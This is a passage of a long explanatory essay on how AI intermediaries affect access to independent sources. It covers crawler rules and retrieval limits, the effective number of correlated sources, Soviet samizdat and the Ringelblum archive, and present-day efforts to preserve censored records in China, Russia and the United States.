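# Keeping independent knowledge sources alive when AI mediates access to information

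## AI systems as the route to information, and what makes a source independent

An AI intermediary is an AI system that answers a person's question from sources the person does not open. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini do this when they look something up on the web, as do AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's search results page. The information still comes mostly from the sources people used before, such as newspapers, archives, encyclopedias, court records and scientific databases, but a growing number of people read only the summary.

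*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has time to master every subject. Even before AI, everyone therefore relied on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other people who knew more. Consulting several of them gives a reader some protection, because comparing them tends to expose a mistake or lie by any one of them. This works only if the sources are separate and the reader can still reach them. An AI intermediary can weaken this protection by taking away the visitors and income that keep a source running. It can also narrow what people read, and whoever controls it has a say over what they see.

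### From the page to the reader

Suppose a reporter at a small local newspaper obtains an inspection file and learns that an engineer warned about cracks in a bridge two years before the county closed it. The newspaper publishes the story online. A month later, someone in another town asks a chatbot whether anyone had warned about the bridge.

The reporter and her editor decide what the page contains. They can rewrite or delete it at any time, and a visitor who sees only the current version can't tell whether it has changed.

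Next, a crawler has to copy the page. Crawlers are programs that visit and copy web pages for search engines, archives or AI companies. The newspaper can state its wishes in robots.txt, a text file at the top level of its site that lists which parts of the site each crawler may copy. *RFC 9309*, the 2022 standard for these files by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes the rules as ones that crawlers are "requested to honor" and says they are "not a form of access authorization". Compliance is therefore voluntary, and a publisher who wants to keep a crawler out for certain needs a password or some other technical barrier.

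AI companies have given publishers more choices. OpenAI gives its search crawler (OAI-SearchBot) and its training crawler (GPTBot) separate names, so the newspaper can let its story into ChatGPT's search results while asking OpenAI not to train new models on it. The newspaper now has less control over another OpenAI program, ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user's request calls for it. *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording that said this program also followed robots.txt. Many websites also hire firms such as Cloudflare and Akamai to filter out unwanted bots. OpenAI advises site owners whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check those filters too, which suggests that some publishers block crawlers unintentionally.

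A web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, is a dated collection of copies of web pages. Its operators run their own crawlers and choose which pages to copy and how often. If one of those crawlers copied the bridge story in its first week, anyone can compare that copy with what the newspaper shows later.

A search company may then add the copied page to an index, the catalogue its search engine consults for each query, and the company sets the rules for ranking pages. An AI developer may add the page to a language model's training data. Training doesn't leave a copy of the page that a reader could request. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, retain some of the page's information but generally not its address or date. A story that appeared once in a local newspaper probably leaves little trace in the parameters, so the answer to the bridge question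 depends almost entirely on retrieval.

Retrieval is the step in which an AI system fetches documents and writes its answer from them. The software turns the question into one or more searches, picks some of the results and adds their text to the model's input. The operator decides whether the software searches, which index it uses and how many pages it takes in. If a local newspaper's report of an engineer's warning ranks twentieth and the software takes the top eight results, the warning never reaches the model, and the person asking sees a fluent answer with no sign that anything is missing.

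When the model composes that answer, its input also includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's question. Most of these instructions concern things like tone and format, but they can also name sources to prefer or topics to avoid, and users do not normally see them. The operator also decides whether links appear beside the text and how prominent they are. Ozturkcan (2026) argues in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures* that companies make such decisions about ranking and citation display behind closed doors, and that outsiders have little chance to contest or audit them. If there is a link, the reader decides whether to open it.

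Older search engines also ranked pages, and a story in twentieth place did badly. But readers got a list and could choose whom to read. Ozturkcan argues that crawling, training, retrieval and synthesis now all happen before the reader sees anything, often inside one company. Google, for instance, runs the crawler, the index, the model and the page where the answer appears.

### How far AI mediation has gone

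Across six countries, the share of people who used a generative AI tool for any purpose in a given week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The institute also runs the largest regular survey of news habits, whose 2026 edition covered 97,520 people in 48 markets. In that survey, 10% had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The figure was 16% among people under 35, 14% in South Korea and 4% in Britain. Several large markets, including the United States, France and Germany, saw no growth.

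About 1% named AI as their main source of news, while 54% had used social media or video networks for news, 52% television and 51% the websites and apps of news organisations. Adding chatbots to the social and video figure raises it only from 54% to 56%, so most people who get news from a chatbot also get it from those networks. Access to information is moving toward AI systems, but they do not yet mediate most access to news.

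The 10% figure covers only standalone chatbots, so it excludes people whose only contact with AI summaries is reading an AI Overview above a list of Google results. By March 2026 Google had rolled out AI Overviews in every surveyed market except France, though it withholds them for breaking news and shows them mainly for more contextual questions. The share of people who come across news through some kind of AI summary must therefore be higher than 10%, but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

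Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% told the institute that they always or often click through to the sources behind an answer. The equivalent click-through shares were 44% for people who use search for news and 36% for those who use social media. PPC Land's *News sites are dying* (2026) wrongly reported that only 4% of chatbot users always or often click through. The 4% is a share of all respondents in the 27 markets where the institute asked the question, and only 9% of those respondents use chatbots for news. The two figures agree, since 42% of 9% is a little under 4%.

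The 42% probably makes chatbots look better for publishers than they are. The Reuters Institute itself warns that people are poor at recalling their own clicks and tend to give the respectable answer. Chatbot news users are also unusually engaged, with 38% in the institute's most engaged group of news consumers, compared with 22% of all respondents. And the search users in the comparison may already be reading AI summaries. The reasons people gave for clicking are more informative. Chatbot users were less likely than search users to want more detail (51% against 59%) and more likely to want to verify the story or learn about its source, so at least some of them treat the answer as a claim to check.

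### When ten outlets are one source

Checking a claim helps only if there is a separate source to check it against. A source is independent if it reached its content on its own and no other party acting alone can alter or silence it. Suppose nine other outlets rewrite the local newspaper's bridge story without looking at the inspection file. If the reporter misread a date, all ten articles have it wrong, and a reader who finds all ten learns hardly more than a reader who finds one.

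Copying on this scale is common. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2019) traced news events through French online media in 2013 and found that only 33% of the content was original. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes, which leaves little time to check them independently.

A short calculation shows how much is lost when reporters rewrite someone else's report instead of examining the evidence themselves. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if the warning happened as if it did not, and the reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. One report raises the odds to three to one, or 75%. If ten reporters had each examined the evidence separately, each report would multiply the odds by three, raising them to about 59,000 to one. But if nine of the ten rewrote the first report, and would have published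 the same thing whether or not it was right, their articles don't change the odds, and the reader should stay at 75%.

The philosopher Zach Barnett suggests testing such cases by asking whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. If two or even twenty thinkers were certain to agree, their shared belief counts only as much as one thinker's belief would alone.

Philosophers dispute how far this goes. Alvin Goldman defended a general principle that opinions which are not independent add no weight. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The bridge case leaves room for this objection. An editor who reprints stories only from local newspapers that have been careful in the past is exercising judgement, so her decision to run the story is some evidence for it.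 The nine articles then add some weight, though far less than nine investigations would.

Most real sources fall somewhere in between, and for them there is a formula. Let n sources each estimate the same quantity with equally large errors, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. When r is 0, one source's mistake tells a reader nothing about another's; when r is 1, they always go wrong together. If each error has variance v, the average of the n estimates has variance

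v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m fully independent estimates has variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources, that is, how many fully independent sources the overlapping set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent sources, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5.

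| Correlation r | 10 sources are worth | 100 sources are worth | Ceiling, however many sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of any two sources have correlation r, no number of such sources is worth more than 1/r independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two, and going from ten sources to a hundred adds less than a fifth of an independent source. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that, in general, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. The formula behind the 1/r limit is also used in survey statistics. Kohli (2026) applies it to AI models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where nine models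 judging the same material were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the French figure for copying can't be converted into an r. The formula also assumes that every pair of sources is about equally correlated, but news articles often fall into groups that share a source. Suppose five of ten articles on the bridge are copies of one report, and the other five are by reporters who each investigated independently, making six separate investigations. If a reader gives all ten articles equal weight, the copied report counts five times, and the ten are equivalent to only 3.3 independent sources. To get the full value of the six investigations, the reader has to know which articles are copies. Retrieval software that fetches ten pages and weights them equally makes the same mistake, and the reader can't correct for it if the answer has no links.

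### Four conditions

The bridge story stays useful to people who ask about it only if a copy exists, the copy is unaltered, people can find it, and it does not depend on the other sources. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Copies disappear for mundane reasons as often as sinister ones. If a local newspaper closes and nobody pays the hosting bill, its pages are lost unless someone else has kept them. Alteration is harder to notice than loss, because an edited page looks just like an original. A reader can detect the change only if someone other than the editor has an earlier copy or a trustworthy record of it.

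People used to find a story by typing the right words into a search engine and scrolling. With an AI intermediary, the page has to be in the index, the retrieval software has to select it, and the answer has to mention or link to it. Most people who ask a chatbot won't find a copy in an archive that no retrieval software reaches, even if the copy is perfect. But making a page easier for readers to find can also expose it to censors. Even robots.txt has this problem, because the file is public and, as Koster and colleagues warn, listing a path in it makes the path discoverable.

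The fourth condition covers two kinds of dependence, and either can occur without the other. Sources may share an origin, as the nine rewrites do, or they may share a keeper, and the calculation for keepers differs from the formula above. Suppose ten archives hold the inspection file and each has a one-in-ten chance of losing it over the next decade. If the losses are unconnected, the chance that all ten lose it is one in ten billion. If all ten rent space from a single hosting company, and the danger is that this company fails or gives in to pressure, the chance is one in ten.

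The nine rewrites of the newspaper's bridge story are poor evidence that the engineer gave the warning, but because they sit on nine separately owned servers, the claim is fairly likely to survive if the newspaper closes. The inspection file doesn't have that protection unless someone copied it too.

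## How samizdat and hidden archives kept records under censorship

Soviet censors read texts before publication or broadcast. People who wanted to read what the censors rejected copied it themselves, usually on a typewriter, and passed the copies to friends. Russians called this samizdat, "self-publishing". Early samizdat was mostly poetry and fiction, but in 1968 a few people in Moscow started a news bulletin, A Chronicle of Current Events, which they and their successors kept going until the early 1980s. They reported searches, arrests, political trials and conditions in labour camps and psychiatric hospitals, which Soviet newspapers ignored or distorted. The 64 surviving issues run to roughly 6,000 typed pages and name about 10,000 people, according to the website of the same name, where the translator John Crowfoot has gathered the English translations.

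### How the editors made an issue

The editors could not print their names or an address, so they collected news through the people who passed the bulletin on. In December 1968, in a notice now online as *Human Rights Year continues, Dec 1968 (5.6)* (2013), they asked anyone with information to tell the person who had supplied their copy, who would tell his own supplier, and so on back to the editors. They warned readers not to trace the chain themselves, because others would take them for police informers. Most people in the network knew only their neighbours in it, so a reader the KGB (the Soviet security police) arrested could name only a few others.

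Alexander Daniel writes in *1968 in Moscow* (2008) that he knows of no samizdat publication other than the Chronicle that gathered news through its own distribution lines. Daniel helped edit the Chronicle, so he is not a neutral judge, but the network clearly grew. The Russian news outlet NeMoskva (2024) counts 34 places in the first year's reports and 233 within ten years. Coverage was still uneven. Little came from Latvia or Azerbaijan, according to the notes to Brown's *Underground News in the USSR* (2017), and the only regular reports from Central Asia concerned Crimean Tatars living there in exile.

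The *Chronicle*'s editors sorted the reports they received, marked anything uncertain as rumour and typed each issue with carbon paper. Typing an issue once produced a top copy and five carbons, according to *The “Chronicle” in Russian*, a page on Crowfoot's website. Each of the six went to a trusted person who typed six more. Daniel puts the first run at 10 to 12 copies, so the editors may have typed some issues twice. Daniel also says that hundreds eventually circulated. Vera Chalidze, who retyped issues in Moscow in her twenties, told Brown that she worried about the KGB following her whenever she carried one, and about the danger to whoever received it.

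When the Chronicle's editors learned of a mistake, they printed a correction in a later issue. The collection *The “Chronicle” about itself* records that issue 2 named the wrong linguist as the expert in a 1966 trial, and issue 5 corrected this. A March 1971 correction withdrew a claim that had made the Soviet authorities look worse than they deserved. The editors had written that Czech newspapers disappeared from the bookstalls before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, but the papers had been on sale until the day of the invasion and had only sold out faster. Martin Dewhirst, a Glasgow lecturer who prepared the Chronicle for radio, told Brown that the editors corrected mistakes so carefully because they did not want the Soviet press to be able to call them dishonest.

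### What retyping did to the text

Three rounds of six copies give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 new copies. Crowfoot's website shows that multiplication with a question mark because nobody knows how many recipients actually typed copies. If all of them did, the 216 copies took 43 typings: one by the editors, six in the next round and 36 in the last. Issue 63 was 230 pages long, so the three rounds would have required typing almost 10,000 pages.

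Each typing also added mistakes. In an April 1969 note, reproduced as *Chronicle’s reliability & accuracy, ’69 (7.14)* (2013), the editors acknowledged that errors in names, dates and numbers grew with every retyping, and that readers could not correct them from context as they could an ordinary misprint. For example, a reader can recognize "arested" as a misspelling but cannot tell from the page that a sentence of seven years should have been five.

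The editors gave no error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each typing introduces errors into 5% of the pages that were still sound, and that nobody corrects them. After three typings, about 14% of pages would be faulty (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143).

| Round | Typings in the round | New copies | Faulty pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5% |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 36 | 216 | 14.3% |

A reader of issue 63 in a third-round copy would have had about 33 bad pages, and comparing it with a friend's copy would have exposed only some of them. Of the 14.3 percent of pages that are bad, 5 percentage points come from the first typing, and those errors are in all 216 copies. Another 4.75 points come from the second round, where each typist's error ends up in 36 copies. Even an error in the last round appears in six copies, because carbons from one typing are identical. Two copies can therefore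 expose each other's errors only if they come from different typings, and the further back their common ancestor is, the more errors a comparison will find. Archive software now makes such comparisons automatically, but a samizdat reader needed a second copy and the time to compare the two by hand.

The editors' corrections fixed errors in the original text, which comparing copies could not reveal. They helped only readers who also received the later issue, and a typist could garble a correction as easily as any other text. On the same 5% assumption, one page of corrections in seven would have been faulty by the third round of retyping.

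The remedy for copying errors was to get a copy that had been through few rounds of copying to a place where someone could print from it. On these figures, a first-round copy that reached New York had faults on 5% of its pages. Setting it in type would have raised that to 9.8%, but the rate would have been the same in every book, however many the publisher printed. A photographic reprint would have added no errors.

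The real copying error rate near the source was probably below 5%. According to an annotation to the April 1969 note, when two copies of the same issue reached the West, they differed only in spelling. The annotator adds that those copies may have come from people near the editors, so we can learn little from them about a copy retyped five times before reaching Odessa. Retyping did introduce some errors. For example, a correction from August 1970 says that "some copies" had identified a defence lawyer as the prosecutor.

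The accuracy of a copy also depended on who typed it. Ann Komaromi, a literary scholar at the University of Toronto who built a database of samizdat periodicals, said in an interview with Alfaro that authors and editors asked typists, mostly women and sometimes paid, for exact copies. Readers who retyped something out of enthusiasm changed it as they liked. Leon Uris's long novel *Exodus* circulated in several Russian versions, some a fraction of its length. But readers of Bulgakov's *The Master and Margarita* corrected mistakes and restored passages that the official censor had cut.

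### Munich, New York, London

Some copies left the country in American and Canadian diplomatic bags, and others went with journalists' mail or travellers. Peter Reddaway, a lecturer at the London School of Economics, published an English edition of the first eleven issues in 1972. Amnesty International translated later ones, and Khronika Press in New York printed the Russian text.

Radio Liberty, a US-funded station in Munich, broadcast to the Soviet Union in its main languages. Its staff collected samizdat texts haphazardly until 1968, when the station brought this work together in one unit. Mario Corti, who later edited documents there, describes the unit's work in a conference paper, *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat*. Each selected document got a number preceded by AS, for Arkhiv Samizdata (Samizdat Archive). Peter Dornan, who ran the unit, insisted that his staff check each text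 for authenticity, retype and annotate it, and where possible index the names in it. They could do this because the station subscribed to nearly every Soviet newspaper available in the West and kept transcripts of Soviet broadcasts and files on Soviet officials. Dornan kept a card index that linked investigators, judges and camp guards to the people they had persecuted.

The unit had assigned numbers to 3,000 documents by the end of 1971, and to more than 6,500 by the time it closed in 1992. Universities and newspapers could subscribe to the documents from 1971. Most arrived at the unit as photocopies, but the few originals included secret recordings of trials and texts in tiny handwriting on cigarette paper. The papers are now at the Open Society Archives in Budapest, where the catalogue still uses the unit's numbers. Anyone may consult, for example, *AS 2350. Arkhiv Khroniki, No. 1* (1975).

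From autumn 1968, Radio Liberty also read the full text of samizdat documents on the air. Listening was risky, but less so than owning a typescript, and the broadcasts reached people who knew nobody in the network. Corti concludes that more Soviet citizens heard samizdat than read it. He quotes a report on a young Moscow teacher who emigrated in 1975 and had listened to Western stations because samizdat never seemed to reach him.

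This arrangement made the record depend on a handful of people abroad. Amnesty published no translations between January 1976 and 1978, and some issues from that period appeared in English only in 1979. Crowfoot thinks one reason was that Reddaway, who annotated every volume, was busy writing a book about Soviet psychiatric hospitals (*About*, 2026). In a quarrel between publishers, Valery Chalidze, the founder of Khronika Press, claimed the exclusive right to publish the Chronicle in the West, and Radio Liberty agreed to keep its own annotated edition for internal use. The Chronicle's editors in Moscow had for years been asking readers to copy the bulletin freely.

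### Issue 59 and other losses

Issue 59 of the samizdat journal *A Chronicle of Current Events*, dated 15 November 1980, never came out. On 20 February 1981, KGB officers searched the Moscow flat of Leonid Vul, one of the editors, and took the manuscript and all its source material. In a statement now online as *A confiscated issue, Nov ’80 (59.0)* (2019), the remaining editors explained why they could not rebuild it. Some of the sources were gone. The manuscript was also in several people's handwriting, so everyone the KGB could now identify withdrew to protect later issues. Amnesty International's 1982 English volume had to print the statement in place of issue 59. In 2014, the daughter of Yury Shikhanovich, who had written much of the issue with Vul, found the draft, the only known text of the issue, in her father's KGB file.

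The same search a few weeks later might have achieved much less, because the first six copies would have left the flat. Uncopied papers were always this vulnerable. In November 1968, searchers took practically all the files of the dissident general Pyotr Grigorenko from his home, according to *News in brief, December 1968 (5.4)* (2013). Their warrant covered only material defaming the Soviet system, but they also took the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

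Anonymity did little to protect the editors. A KGB memorandum of 11 June 1968, which the Bukovsky Archive (2016) has published in translation, names Natalya Gorbanevskaya, the first editor, and two of her friends. It is dated only six weeks after the first issue. The KGB arrested her in December 1969, and the authorities then confined her in a psychiatric hospital. According to NeMoskva, further arrests followed about every two years.

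The worst interruption began in 1972, when the KGB arrested two people close to the bulletin, broke them under interrogation and threatened more arrests if new issues appeared. The editors stopped for about a year and a half. In May 1974 Sergei Kovalyov, Tatyana Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich gave foreign journalists three overdue issues at once and openly took responsibility for distributing them. A court sentenced Kovalyov to seven years in a labour camp, Khodorovich left the country under pressure, and Velikanova went to a camp after her arrest in 1979. Others took over each time, but new issues took longer to appear. Issue 63, dated December 1981, reached Moscow readers in March 1983. Shikhanovich's arrest that November ended the bulletin, and issue 65 never circulated.

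### Who read it, and who believed it

Historians disagree about how much samizdat mattered. Daniel cites a contemporary count of 738 people who signed petitions against the Moscow trial that filled the Chronicle's first issue. He calls that a mere handful for so large a country, though many were prominent scientists and artists. Paper copies circulated mostly among educated people in the big cities, so some scholars have dismissed dissidence as an elite activity with no visible effect on the regime. In *Soviet Samizdat*, Komaromi (2022) replies that this test is too narrow, because copying and sharing texts changed how people saw themselves and created communities outside the state's control. She makes a good case that samizdat mattered to those who took part, but does not show that outsiders learned much from it, and radio was probably more important for them.

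Some Western specialists at first accepted the official Soviet view that samizdat was fabricated or unreliable. A New York Times correspondent in Moscow turned down the physicist Andrei Sakharov's 1968 essay on intellectual freedom because he suspected a forgery, and the paper published it that July only after a Dutch newspaper had. The Chronicle gradually earned a better reputation. Dewhirst remembered very few factual errors and said that Radio Liberty gave new issues priority. His testimony and Reddaway's deserve weight, but both had worked hard to spread the bulletin. The editors could check few of their facts in reference books. The best evidence of their honesty is probably the corrections they printed, including the one about Czech newspapers, which a propagandist would have had no reason to print.

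Corti and the historian Friederike Kind-Kovács also disagree about how the texts got out. She has written that Radio Liberty set up an illegal network with agents on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Corti flatly rejects this and says that émigrés, Amnesty and other outsiders brought the documents to Munich. The collection consists mostly of photocopies, which fits his account but does not prove it.

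There is less dispute that Western interest shaped what survived abroad. Radio Liberty collected trial reports and appeals and largely left literature to émigré publishers. Komaromi told Alfaro that the politics of the time let only certain kinds of samizdat reach an international public, and that much of the cultural work is still missing from the histories.

### A record buried for later readers

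The Chronicle's editors wanted readers immediately, but the historian Emanuel Ringelblum collected records for future readers. He organised an archive in the Warsaw ghetto, which the German occupiers sealed in November 1940. His group met on Saturdays and called itself Oyneg Shabes, Yiddish for "joy of the Sabbath". Its fifty or sixty members included teachers, writers, economists and a rabbi. They gathered diaries, German posters, underground newspapers, ration cards, tram tickets, sweet wrappers and children's school essays. They also interviewed refugees and commissioned studies of subjects such as smuggling, hunger and relief work. Ringelblum wanted several people to describe the same event so that a later historian could compare their accounts. These were separate testimonies, unlike 216 copies descended from one typescript.

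The group also tried to reach the outside world. Early in 1942 it recorded the account of a man who had escaped from the killing centre at Chełmno, and it passed reports to the Polish underground. That June the BBC broadcast news of the mass murder of Polish Jews.

In August 1942, while the Germans were deporting the ghetto's inhabitants to the Treblinka death camp, the teacher Israel Lichtenstein and two former pupils buried ten metal boxes of documents beneath a school at 68 Nowolipki Street. Members of the group buried two milk cans of papers at the same address in February 1943. They hid a third cache on Świętojerska Street shortly before the ghetto uprising that April.

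The Germans killed Ringelblum and many other members. Three of those most closely involved survived: Rachel Auerbach and the married couple Hersz and Bluma Wasser. Hersz Wasser knew where the boxes were, and searchers dug them out of the rubble in September 1946. Water had damaged many pages. Building workers came across the milk cans in December 1950. Nobody has found the third cache. The Jewish Historical Institute in Warsaw holds the recovered material, about 35,000 pages.

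Three of the group's sixty members, or 5%, survived the war. If each member had an independent 5% chance of surviving, the group would have had to tell 14 people about a hiding place to have an even chance that at least one would live to reveal it. Members' chances were far from independent, however, because a single raid could take several of them. Telling more people also increased the risk that the Gestapo would learn the location through torture.

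### What worked, and at what price

Copying has to begin early. The KGB could suppress issue 59 of the *Chronicle of Current Events* because its text was all in one flat, but no search could have recovered every copy of issue 58 once it was circulating. Early copying is also dangerous, because a draft contains handwriting that can identify the writer, while a typed issue does not.

The copies also need keepers who answer to different authorities. The KGB could search a dozen Moscow flats, just as one hosting company's failure could take down ten archives that rent from it. The copies in Munich and New York faced budget cuts, copyright quarrels and overworked translators, but these problems rarely came at the same time as a Moscow search. The Chronicle still needs separate keepers. In August 2026 Crowfoot could no longer find the Russian originals through his site's menu, which had linked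 to a copy that the Russian human rights group Memorial put online.

Samizdat editors kept the original text visible beside its correction, partly because they could not recall an issue that strangers were already retyping. Readers could see both what the editors had first written and what they now believed. A website editor can overwrite a mistake, so readers get the same protection only if the editor chooses to keep the original visible.

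Finally, someone out of danger has to be able to find the record. Dornan numbered and indexed samizdat in Munich so that people could find it, and Wasser remembered where the boxes were hidden in Warsaw. Secrecy makes records harder to find, so a hidden archive needs a plan for when hiding no longer helps. Volunteers who use crawlers to save deleted web pages today face most of the same choices.

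AI intermediaries create a different difficulty. Soviet censors made texts scarce, and people responded by copying, smuggling and burying them. With an AI intermediary, a text can stay online, free to anyone, and hardly be read, even though nobody has forbidden it. Even 216 perfect copies of the bridge story would not help if all of them ranked too low for the retrieval software to read. Readers also have less reason to look elsewhere, because they can't see that anything is missing. Soviet citizens, by contrast, put little trust in their own newspapers, as Corti remarks, so some of them turned to foreign radio.

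Radio Liberty's listeners also relied on an intermediary, since people in Munich chose which documents to broadcast. But the announcers read those documents in full, most of them with their authors' names, whereas an AI intermediary usually gives a summary in its own words.

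## How people save banned and deleted records online

Anyone with an internet connection can copy an article in seconds, without the mistakes that crept into samizdat each time someone retyped it. They still have to copy a page before it disappears and keep the copy where a censor can't easily shut it off. The danger depends on the country. Chinese police have jailed volunteers for republishing deleted articles. American archivists work openly and worry more about money and about surveys the government has stopped running.

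### China: deleted articles on a programmers' website

Chinese social media companies delete much of the published material that the authorities object to. Terminus2049 collected deleted articles, mostly from WeChat and Sina Weibo, two of the country's largest platforms. Chen Kun and Cai Wei started it on 22 April 2018, according to NGOCN's *英文周报Weekly Newsletter* (2021), which is now hosted on a backup copy of the Chinese outlet's website. They put the collection on GitHub, an American site for storing and sharing code.

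The Taipei Times (2021) reported that China had blocked most similar databases but not GitHub. The site encrypts its traffic, so a censor watching a connection can tell that someone is visiting GitHub but not which page. The government must block all of it or none of it, and Chinese software developers need it for their work. Human Rights Watch (2020) noted that the authorities had occasionally tried to block GitHub but had never fully done so, perhaps for that reason.

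GitHub also keeps every earlier version of a file and lets any visitor download a whole collection with its history. It labels each version with a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Someone who had downloaded Terminus2049 early could therefore detect later tampering. The hash could not show whether the volunteers had copied an article faithfully, because checking that required the original, which the platform that published it had deleted.

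By April 2020 the collection held more than 600 articles. About 100 concerned Covid-19, including personal accounts from Wuhan and criticism of the government's initial cover-up. Others covered sexual harassment at universities and the eviction of migrant workers from Beijing, according to the press-freedom group CPJ. On 19 April 2020 Beijing police arrested Cai, his girlfriend Tang Hongbo and Chen Kun's younger brother, Chen Mei. According to Dui Hua's *Two young activists behind Terminus2049 sentenced and released*, Cai and Chen Mei stood trial on 11 May 2021 for "picking quarrels and stirring up trouble", a charge Chinese prosecutors often bring against peaceful critics. That August the court sentenced each to 15 months, and they went free two days later because they had already served the time. The indictment cited nearly the whole collection, around 600 articles according to Radio Free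 Asia's *Researchers Jailed Over Github Stash of Pandemic Content Banned in China*.

CPJ's staff could still read the site after the arrests, but nobody had added anything since 2 April 2020. The articles stayed online because the censor was reluctant to block the host, but this did not protect the people who collected them.

The China Unofficial Archives operates from outside the country and names few of its staff. Its founder, Ian Johnson, is an American writer and former journalist. The site opened on 13 December 2023 with hundreds of underground periodicals, books and films (Johnson, *Curator Note 1*, 2023). People in China were already passing such works around as PDFs. But a reader who received one book on the Cultural Revolution by email had no way of knowing what else existed (Johnson, *China Unofficial Archives launch*). The site lets readers sort everything by topic, era, creator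 and format.

The China Unofficial Archives at first linked to copies of films on other people's YouTube channels, where they could disappear at any time. Its staff then began moving the films to the archive's own channel. They had 13 films there and another 150 to add. This reduces the archive's dependence on other channel owners, but once all 163 films are on one channel, YouTube could remove them with a single decision.

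China Digital Times, a website run from the United States, still logs what Chinese platforms delete. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026), the site's January 2026 list covered posts about Venezuela and about a heating crisis in rural Hebei, on which censors removed even mild or positive comments.

### Russia: newspapers abroad, papers at home

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian authorities blocked dozens of news outlets and opened cases against dozens of journalists. Many articles were also deleted by hand from the outlets' own archives, according to the Harriman Institute's *Russian Independent Media Archive and the Task of Resistance to Media Censorship* (2024). A newsroom that holds the only copy of its past work can be pressured to erase it.

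The writer M. Gessen took the problem to Peter Barbey, a former publisher of *The Village Voice*, who agreed to pay for a rescue. Gessen built the Russian Independent Media Archive (RIMA) with several Russian colleagues, the writers' organisation PEN America and Bard College in New York. In 2023 it held more than 500,000 articles from 13 outlets, according to Scoop's *Preserving Russia’s Independent Journalism*. It later grew to 129 outlets, according to Nieman Reports' *Unerased*. Anyone can search it. It holds articles from the small outlet Novy Fokus, including the one for which the journalist Mikhail Afanasiev was imprisoned, according to PEN America's *Russian Independent Media Archive*.

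After three years, PEN America and Bard expanded the project to other languages under the name Kronika. It has taken in the work of elPeriódico, a Guatemalan investigative newspaper that closed in 2022, and of ten other Central American outlets. Newsday reported that Kronika has also secured the archive of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Russian service, the successor to the Munich station that numbered and broadcast samizdat. American budget cuts were threatening the service's survival.

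The collections of Memorial, an organisation that has documented Soviet repression since the late 1980s, are much harder to move than the web pages that RIMA's staff could copy from New York. They include tens of thousands of documents on the victims, thousands of memoirs and hundreds of personal collections, according to DW. Russian courts ordered Memorial's dissolution in December 2021. The order did not cover Moscow Memorial, the separate body that legally owned the archives, but Memorial's staff feared that the state would "nationalize" the archives anyway, the Kennan Institute reported.

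Sending papers abroad saved much of the samizdat record, but in Perm it led to a prosecution. In April 2024 a court convicted Alexander Chernyshov, a former chair of the successor to Memorial's Perm branch, of trying to smuggle archive documents to Germany, according to Human Rights Without Frontiers' *RUSSIA*.

Members of Memorial who left Russia re-founded it in Switzerland in 2023. Russian prosecutors designated the Swiss association "undesirable" on 17 February 2026, as Memorial (2026) announced. On 9 April the Supreme Court declared Memorial "extremist", so anyone who takes part in its work in Russia risks a long prison sentence, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). In June the state's financial watchdog added Memorial and 35 supposed subdivisions to its register of extremists. At least two of these have no obvious link to Memorial, according to Mediazona's *Russia adds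 Memorial and 35 “offshoots” to “extremist organisations” register* (2026).

Memorial now has no staff or volunteers in Russia and refuses donations from Russian bank cards to protect the donors, according to New Dosh's *Memorial Banned in Russia* (2026). DW says the ruling makes it possible to seize the archive but does not report that this has happened. If the archive were seized, scans already abroad would survive, but unscanned memoirs would be lost. The state has also replaced Moscow's Gulag museum with one about the Nazi genocide of the Soviet people, according to Meduza's *Moscow's Gulag Museum won a Council of Europe prize for its honesty* (2026).

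### The United States: how much disappeared

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and signed executive orders on diversity programmes and gender, federal agencies took material offline to comply. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Shortlist of Federal Data the Trump Administration Has Tampered With* (2025), tallies at the time found that about 8,000 web pages and 3,000 datasets had been removed or changed.

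The figure of 3,000 datasets generally goes back to the counter on Data.gov, the government's data catalogue. In late January it fell from 307,854 entries to 305,564, as 404 Media's *Archivists Work to Identify and Save the Thousands of Datasets Disappearing* reported. But Data.gov only indexes datasets, using lists that the agencies keep, and doesn't hold the data itself. Christopher Marcum, a former senior statistician at the White House budget office, explained in the Library Innovation Lab interview *Libraries and Public Access to Federal Data* (2026) that if an agency grouped five datasets into one collection, the counter fell by four even though no data had been removed.

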